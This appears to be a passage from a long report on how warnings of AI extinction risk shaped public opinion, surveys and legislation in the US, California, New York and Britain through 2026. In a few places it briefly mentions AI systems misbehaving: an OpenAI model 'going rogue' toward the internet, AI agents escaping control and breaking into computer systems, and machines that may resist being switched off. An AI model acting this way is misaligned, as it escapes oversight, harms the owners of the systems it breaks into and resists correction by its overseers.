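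Many more people made the objection after the extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature*'s editors urged readers in June 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that a week later the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna made a similar argument in Scientific American that year. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords told British policymakers not to let apocalyptic concerns distract them from more immediate problems. The paper adds that rich countries' fear of future suffering can leave them ignorant of actual suffering in poorer ones.

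Coxon's resignation revived the argument. Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) called existential risk a "highly convenient" subject for companies, whose leaders had raised it just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) blamed exaggerated claims about AI's abilities for its premature use in war and health care. Some conservatives share the objection. Welborn's *AI Doomsday Warnings Distract from More Imminent AI Concerns* (2026) had made it on the right-wing site HotAir that June.

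Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but cited the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that such claims can create a smokescreen even if nobody intends one. Ball also complained that reports of an OpenAI model "going rogue" hid the company's responsibility, since its engineers had turned safeguards off and left the model a route to the internet. But the incident was both a present harm and a small loss of control, so people worried about either had reason to want OpenAI to secure its tests better.

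The distraction objection depends on causal claims. In the version that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and companies still have to deal with present harms that damage their brands.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

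Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about present harms. They recruited 10,800 different people through Prolific in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences between outlets would not affect the answers.

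In the February study, participants then rated only how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The June study used all three questions.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed ratings of immediate risks, compared with the control group. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and some results would appear significant by chance.

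| Rating of AI's immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

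Only one of the seven ratings fell. The fall was in the May study, with a p-value very close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger June study. Based on the June figures, any true fall in the likelihood or impact rating was probably smaller than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. The same headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

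Participants in every group thought immediate risks were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equally on impact. Anyone who pictured the end of humanity should have rated it far worse than biased decisions or lost jobs, so many participants may not have taken the question literally, or may have given every serious problem a high score.

### What the experiments leave untested

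People can give high ratings to any number of problems, but they have limited time and money to spend on them, and the claim about distraction concerns those limits. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which is closer to a real choice, but the article reports only the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from reading months of news about extinction. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

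Institutions might get distracted even if individuals do not, because front-page space, foundation budgets and time for legislative hearings are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they do not settle whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted from present harms. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

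In news coverage up to late 2024, existential risk was far rarer than social harms such as job losses, so extinction had hardly replaced other subjects in the news. Long interviews can have a different balance. *Why They Disagree* identified 209 conclusions about existential risk on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, compared with 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. Neither comparison shows whether attention to one subject reduced attention to another. To find out, researchers would have to check whether coverage of bias or job losses fell when extinction was in the news, and do the same for grants.

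### Messages that people say would make them act

People who believe a warning may not act on it. The Harvard book talk raised some people's estimates of the risk, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* has no follow-up on what they did afterward. Hoes and Gilardi asked participants whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but did not include the results in the article itself.

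In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked about action more directly. They surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people most likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations. They take the risk of extinction seriously but doubt that talking about it will build a movement.

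The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. Its score rose when respondents picked it as most compelling and fell when they picked it as least compelling, so a score near zero means that the two happened about equally often. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from rating every message highly.

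Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, while inequality and mental health did poorly and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

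Because the scores are relative, some theme had to come last, even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also lower a theme's score a lot. This happened to mental health, where a message about AI as a therapist scored very low. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. The avoidance of death is the least convincing reason, because the children theme did well even though people in focus groups kept connecting it with teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots.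 A lack of personal connection fits the results better. In an earlier survey in five countries, 57 percent of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

But parents don't necessarily keep the themes apart. That September, *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) described parents who wondered whether AI would end humanity before their children grew up. A message about extinction that mentioned the reader's children might have done much better than an abstract one.

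The high score for jobs may also overstate people's willingness to act. In focus groups, people cared about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A movement also doesn't need the average voter, so a theme that doesn't move most people could still motivate a committed minority, as the risk of extinction from AI has for those who already campaign against it.

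A better test would measure what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to a chatbot that argued for a real petition made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it. The topics included nuclear disarmament, so people will at least sign a petition about a danger they have never experienced. Nobody seems to have run the same test with a warning about AI.

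### Did the warnings raise interest in regulation?

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that three years of prominent warnings produced little public interest in regulating AI. They cite a chart of worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" from August 2021 to September 2025, which does not include searches about regulation. The chart's main peak came when the extinction statement appeared in late May 2023, so the statement did get people to look up the subject, though only briefly and from a very low base.

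Another of their charts does include "AI regulation", and the line stays near zero until August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" jumped after news of a Californian teenager's death. But Google scales every line on a chart to the chart's highest point, so a large spike in one term can almost hide a real increase in another. A separate chart for "AI regulation" would be much more informative, though few people who want stricter rules would search for that phrase anyway. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and are a limited measure of public concern.

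The events of September 2026 are harder to reconcile with their view. The Otago Daily Times' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules* reported that members of Congress were asking for new rules within days of Coxon's resignation. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen calling for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime". Testing before release is one of the measures Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped to win by campaigning on everyday harms.

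It is less clear whether the public did much in response to the warning. Care2's petition for a federal AI safety law, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, had 29,455 signatures by late October. That is few for a warning that spread so widely, although most people who saw it probably never saw the petition.

The summer's incidents also make September an imperfect test. Trippenbach and colleagues had argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example, and the AI agents that escaped in 2026 were such an example. Their advice against leading with extinction may have been sound in 2025 but out of date a year later.

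Their alternative faces almost the reverse of the distraction objection. They hope that public anger about jobs or chatbots will lead to audits, liability rules and safety testing that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that it might instead lead to measures such as age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to stop a more capable system from escaping human control.

### Warnings and support for regulation

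Messages about everyday harms can increase support for regulation, but perhaps not by much. In a May 2024 experiment, later published in *Science Communication*, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a short definition of AI. Some also read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either AI's benefits or its risks. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education.

The article on risks made people more pessimistic about AI's effects on these parts of life, by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. Support for further AI development fell by 0.67 points, but the paper gives identical figures for a question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one set may be a misprint. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points. The article on benefits made people more optimistic but did not reduce support for regulation.

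People who read about risks also became less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, so warnings may somewhat reduce trust in researchers.

The experiment may exaggerate these effects. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 who had read about benefits and 877 who had read about risks. If the three groups started out the same size, the two article groups lost roughly a third of their members, and those who stayed may have been more interested in the subject.

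A much shorter warning had less effect. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed some people a one-sentence warning that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Of these, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who saw no such warning.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that a message about AI's harm to the environment also raised support for regulation, and the Oxford dissertation found the same effect for articles about catastrophe. Extinction may do poorly when people have to pick one message out of four, but a warning about it could still win support for new rules.

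### Why some people reject the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the extinction statement and 26 percent disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, it recruited a new sample of 1,101 people through Prolific and asked them to explain their answers. It then categorized the explanations of the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one reason.

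| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason respondents gave is close to the distraction objection, but critics such as Lennard and Ball write about harms from AI itself, whereas many respondents named climate change or said that AI was less serious than nuclear war or pandemics. The statement's wording probably encouraged this by inviting readers to compare AI with those last two dangers. Someone who rejects the comparison could still support action on AI.

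Among those who disagreed, 43.3 percent of the younger half said it was because other problems mattered more, compared with 27.8 percent of the older half. Rethink Priorities had not planned this comparison, so another survey would need to confirm it.

Many of those who said AI was not yet a threat seemed to think no further argument was needed. Unlike Andrew Ng, most did not explain why the world should wait. They answered before AI agents broke into real computer systems in 2026, so fewer people might give that answer today.

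Campaigners often worry about sounding like science fiction, but hardly any respondents gave that as a reason. It may still have influenced them, because people don't always know why they believe something, and it is more respectable to say that other problems matter more than to say that AI risk sounds like a film.

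## The record in the US Congress and state legislatures

Few voters who fear extinction from AI make it a priority, but legislators can act without waiting for them. Many American legislators have heard researchers' warnings directly. They have questioned Bengio, Russell and Hinton, quoted Hinton's estimate of the risk on the Senate floor, and written some of the researchers' proposals into bills. The resulting laws, in California and New York, mainly require large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Most researchers who campaigned for rules had wanted more.

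### The Senate hearings of 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted an old blog post in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs until Marcus told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear. Altman then said he was afraid the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

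Some of the testimony at the hearing explained the basics of AI. Altman wrote, in testimony reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, that language models respond to people by predicting the next likely word. He also asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. Marcus wanted safety reviews before release, like those the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines.

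The subcommittee heard Amodei, Bengio and Russell on 25 July. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Future is Here* (2023), counted this as the full committee's fifth AI hearing of the year. Bengio and Russell had both signed the pause letter, as the Press Herald noted. This time Blumenthal raised loss of control himself, asking about "superhuman AI" that could, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply, according to his office's *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*.

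All three witnesses had signed the extinction statement since the May hearing, and the statement plausibly influenced Blumenthal's questions. But he had invited three people known for their concern about extinction, so he may have become interested earlier, for reasons that aren't in any transcript.

According to the privacy association IAPP, Bengio told the senators that human-level AI could be a few years or decades away, and that five years would be "really worrisome" because preparing for it would take longer. He stressed regulation and liability, and thought the right rules might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely, though that number was a guess, like Hinton's 10 to 20 percent. Russell proposed requiring a kill switch that would activate if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Three years later, after AI agents had broken into other computers, members of both parties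 were promoting bills for kill switches.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed an independent body to license powerful models. Congress did not enact the proposal. Altman had also asked for licences, so the researchers' warnings can't fully explain why the senators proposed them.

A year later the subcommittee heard from former insiders, including William Saunders, who had signed *A Right to Warn*. Although it had invited people who worry about catastrophe, the discussion did not stay on that subject. Tech Policy Press's transcript, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, has a long passage on foreign election interference, sexual deepfakes of schoolchildren and cloned voices.

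### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran nine closed sessions on AI between September and December 2023. He organised them with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Michael Capps, an AI executive who took part in one, told Fortune (2023) that about 80 congressional staff were taking notes and that other senators kept dropping in to listen. He thought excluding the press helped people concentrate. He praised the senators for asking about explainability, which is whether anyone can tell why a system gave a particular answer.

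One session in December covered "doomsday scenarios". Bengio, Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Andrew Ng attended, so the senators heard from both sides. The four organisers published a roadmap in May 2024, recommending $32 billion a year for AI research and asking Senate committees to examine how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. Bengio had asked for binding rules. The organisers' support for studying the risk was roughly what the signatories of the January 2015 letter had wanted.

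Congress passed few laws on AI in these years. More than 150 AI bills were introduced in one recent Congress and none became law, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The annual defence bills are a partial exception. The one Congress passed in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on artificial general intelligence.

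### California's SB 1047

Researchers came closest to a strong law in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, was an official co-sponsor and helped to promote the bill from the start.

The bill covered "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon built with AI's help or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. It did not list extinction. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if their models caused harm. The bill included two of the pause letter's demands, audits and liability, but would not have paused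 AI development.

Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill in a public letter that August, calling it a bare minimum. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also backed it. LeCun, Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, so legislators could cite a well-known researcher for either vote.

The legislature passed the bill by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The warnings had apparently persuaded him to support the idea of a law, at least publicly, but not to sign this one. Several large companies had also lobbied against it.

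### The laws that California and New York passed

Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. After they reported, Wiener wrote a weaker bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a firm like OpenAI.

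In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Hinton and Bengio also supported. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after the sponsors agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

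The table compares the vetoed bill with the two laws. The pause, audits and liability come from the pause letter, the shutdown requirement from Russell's testimony, and the protection for staff from *A Right to Warn*.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training the most powerful systems | No | No | No |
| Compulsory independent audits | Yes | No | No |
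| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports of serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The clearest link between a letter and a law is whistleblower protection. *A Right to Warn* asked for an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns, and SB 53 requires large developers to provide one inside the company. But Wiener had put whistleblower protection into SB 1047 before the letter came out, so the letter probably strengthened an existing idea.

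### The vote on a moratorium

Congress nearly stopped both states from enforcing such laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz championed the moratorium in the Senate, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

The vote is poor evidence that senators feared a catastrophe. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, was mostly concerned about children's safety online and AI copying musicians' voices. Many state officials objected to losing their powers. Amodei had argued against the moratorium in the New York Times, but many people who never mention extinction had also argued against it. The margin also exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost.

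Researchers had still gained something from the vote. If the moratorium had passed, California would probably have been unable to enforce SB 53.

### Congress after Coxon's resignation

Within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September 2026, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that most were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. But a senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility.

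Coxon probably added urgency to work already under way on a Senate AI safety bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, described lawmakers as jolted awake by him, but also reported, two days after the resignation, that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. They could hardly have negotiated it in two days. The News International went further than Gold, crediting Coxon with getting Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, to work on the same bill after years in which Congress had ignored similar warnings.

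The same is true of several other proposals. The table gives their position at the start of October.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation bill | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Set up a federal programme to assess advanced AI | Sponsors asking for a vote |
| House kill-switch bill | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make developers include a shutdown that a person can activate | No vote before the recess |
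| Frontier Act | Trahan (D), Obernolte (R) | Regulate AI comprehensively | No vote before the recess |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Kennedy (R) | Require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the US | Blocked on 16 September |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D) | Strengthen AI safety | Blocked on 29 September |
| Duty-of-care draft | Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Make developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Talks stalled |
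| Pause and ban | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the measure closest to the researchers' best-known demands. It combines the halt in the pause letter with the ban in the *Statement on Superintelligence*. They announced it in the days after Coxon's resignation, but Sanders had worked with Hinton well before that. At a Georgetown University event in November 2025, the two men argued that AI could hurt working-class people by replacing their jobs, according to The Hoya's *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse*.

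Sanders often connects AI with inequality. In a 2026 Senate speech that appears to be his, published in the Congressional Record by GovInfo, the speaker asks whether billionaires are investing in AI to help people who struggle to pay for groceries. Counting the word "extinction" in the Record would measure the warnings' influence only roughly, because a senator who takes the danger seriously may spend most of a speech on something else.

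Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in September 2025, about three weeks before the *Statement on Superintelligence* and almost a year before Coxon resigned. They used the events of 2026 to press congressional leaders for a vote. They wrote in a letter that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the threat to computer systems (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That remark refers to the summer's hacks and does not depend on any researcher's resignation.

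### The kill-switch bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, signed the extinction statement in 2023, which directly connects his bill to the warnings. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, was more cautious after Coxon's resignation, writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking.

On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his own kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether the bill's broad requirement would make doctors build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused because another study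 could cause more delay.

Both senators were discussing an idea that, ten years earlier, the White House had told policymakers to largely set aside. Kennedy warned of recursive self-improvement, which Hawking, Russell and their co-authors had described in their 2014 op-ed. He also said that a model could become "the Terminator", according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). Their remarks are good evidence that the subject had reached the Senate's agenda, though films clearly helped put it there.

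Hinton told CNN that week that a kill switch would not work in the long run. Russell had discussed one reason in his Reith Lectures, that a machine may resist being switched off. Lawmakers in both parties had chosen a remedy that Hinton, the most famous person warning them, considered inadequate. A kill switch is easy to understand, which is a political advantage.

### Hinton's briefing

Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties, also on 16 September. Curi (2026) reported the plan the day after Coxon resigned, in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*. The speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face hack, and they had an hour, according to Stan (2026) in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

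Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) reports that he thought the companies' promises to slow down were better than nothing, but that the government needed independent evaluators to test models. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. Hinton had signed the call to ban superintelligence the year before, but his emphasis in September was much closer to Hawley and Blumenthal's bill than to the pause his host wanted.

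Hinton told the Atlantic that the senators responded well to a comparison between AI regulation and the FDA's checks on medicines. Marcus had made the same comparison to the Senate in May 2023. Because Hinton's meeting was private, most of what the public knows about the senators' reactions comes from Hinton, who may have misjudged them.

### Why the bills stalled

The House had four working days left before a six-week recess when Solender described the panic in Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but none on broader AI legislation. On 13 September he told CNN that Congress should "not smother American innovation". President Trump went further the next day, calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

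Trump's post was the clearest cue any party leader had given on extinction. It came four days before YouGov began its September poll, so it may have widened the gap between the parties in that poll, but a smaller gap already existed in the spring. Republicans in Congress did not all follow Trump. Some dismissed the warnings as a money grab, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), while Kennedy and Hawley wanted new rules.

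Democrats also disagreed about what to do. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued from the left that existing laws gave the government ways to act. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, the Washington Examiner's Touchberry (2026) found that both parties were internally divided and that Democrats generally favoured stricter rules.

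The Cruz–Klobuchar draft had the best chance of passing because it had the Republican leader's support. Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) that negotiators wanted to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. California had tried to impose a similar duty with SB 1047. The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Supporters of regulation would have had to give up existing state laws in exchange for stronger but untested federal powers.

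The talks had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that he was frustrated and that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election. That same day he blocked a different AI safety bill when Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent. Warner said he would keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The most widely seen warning about AI risk to date had led to three weeks of proposals, but neither chamber had passed any of them.

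### Lobbying and media attention

Campaigners had been talking to legislators long before Coxon posted anything. ControlAI, a group that wants a ban on superintelligence, had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). That could be about one in six congressional offices. ControlAI also says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. These figures measure the group's effort rather than its influence, since a briefing may mean half an hour with a junior aide.

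Other advocates had people inside Congress. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that takes existential risk seriously, was funding staff in all three Senate offices that worked with Schumer on AI. Critics told Politico that such staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. The funding does not prove that these staff changed any senator's mind, but unlike viewers of *60 Minutes*, they could suggest witnesses and comment on drafts.

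Some members of Congress were also worried before September. Earlier in 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a quiet discussion of AI with executives and academics, and fears of destruction came up, according to an article republished by Rep. Min's office. One member, Yassamin Ansari, was more concerned about AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran.

Lobbyists then used the public warnings to argue for regulation. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" required a strong response. The letter (ARI, 2026) describes advanced AI as posing "plausibly existential risks to humanity" and asks for binding safety standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of strong state laws. The next day, ARI's president, Brad Carson, wrote about the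 insiders' warnings in a Fortune article, *The people building the most powerful AI* (Carson, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm also signed the letter. They kept the call for audits from the 2023 pause letter but dropped the demand for a pause that had made it famous, presumably because they thought senators might agree to the rest. The Institute for Family Studies, a socially conservative group, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, signed too, and a demand for a pause would have made such a broad coalition harder to hold together.

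Lobbying seems to explain the content of the bills better than media attention does. Sponsors had written several of them before September, with provisions that advocates had been suggesting for years. Media attention better explains why dozens of members spoke out in the same week. The summer's cyberattacks contributed to both. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse (2026) attributes lawmakers' concern mainly to these attacks. The letters to Senate leaders support this, because both ARI and the two senators gave the attacks as their first reason.

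### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI was a newly prominent campaign issue but did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This fits the low priority voters had given AI in earlier polls. Transformer also found that pro-safety campaign groups had done well and the industry's groups had done poorly.

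Every bill in the table of federal proposals lapses on 3 January unless the outgoing Congress acts on it first, and sponsors will have to reintroduce those that lapse. Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee, which would have considered his draft with Klobuchar. Democrats will be able to take up AI in 2027, as many of them told Solender in September they would if they won.

A select committee on AI looks like the easiest promise to keep. The House can create one without the Senate or the president. Senator Ruben Gallego publicly proposed one after Coxon's resignation, and Lieu had privately suggested the idea to the Democratic leadership. Some members worried that it would intrude on existing committees, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided by mid-September. But most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support. Even the anonymous sceptic liked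 it, because the committee would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI.

A federal AI law would be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and if Trump vetoed one, overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. These would bring more researchers before legislators, as in 2023.

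The state laws remain the main constraint on AI companies. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A new federal compromise could override them, as the Cruz–Klobuchar draft would have done.

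## The record in Britain, the European Union, China and the United Nations

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, commented on the extinction statement within days, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, did so within two weeks. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence statement aloud in full in her main speech of the year.

A government can repeat a warning without committing to anything, but an institution at least requires money and staff, and a law can make companies change what they do. The table therefore lists language, institutions and legal duties separately.

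| | Official language | New institution | Duties on companies aimed at catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sunak quoted the extinction statement, October 2023 | AI Safety Institute | None by the end of 2025 |
| European Union | Von der Leyen quoted it, September 2023 | AI Office | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful models |
| China | A safety framework described AI seizing control from humans, September 2024 | China AI Safety and Development Association | None specific to loss of control by the end of 2025 |
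| United Nations | Guterres endorsed the warnings, June 2023 | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | None |

### Britain

The British government was already discussing existential risk when the extinction statement appeared. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street, and the official account lists "existential threats" among the subjects discussed. Six days later all three executives signed the statement. Sunak said the reports would concern people and he wanted to reassure them that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. The statement probably helped him justify the summit, but he already knew of the idea before it was published.

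The warnings had a clearer effect on a new public body. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million taskforce to help Britain build and adopt large AI models. In June it chose as chair Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published a Financial Times essay calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". By September Bengio and Paul Christiano were advising the taskforce, and its main job had become testing advanced models for dangerous abilities. In November it became the AI Safety Institute. The government had committed the money before the extinction statement, but the taskforce's emphasis on danger grew after it, under people who had publicly warned about the risks.

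In a speech on 26 October, Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk now and that some experts thought it would never happen. He added that Britain would not rush to regulate. He paid for research and put off a law, which would be a reasonable course for a prime minister who half believed the warnings.

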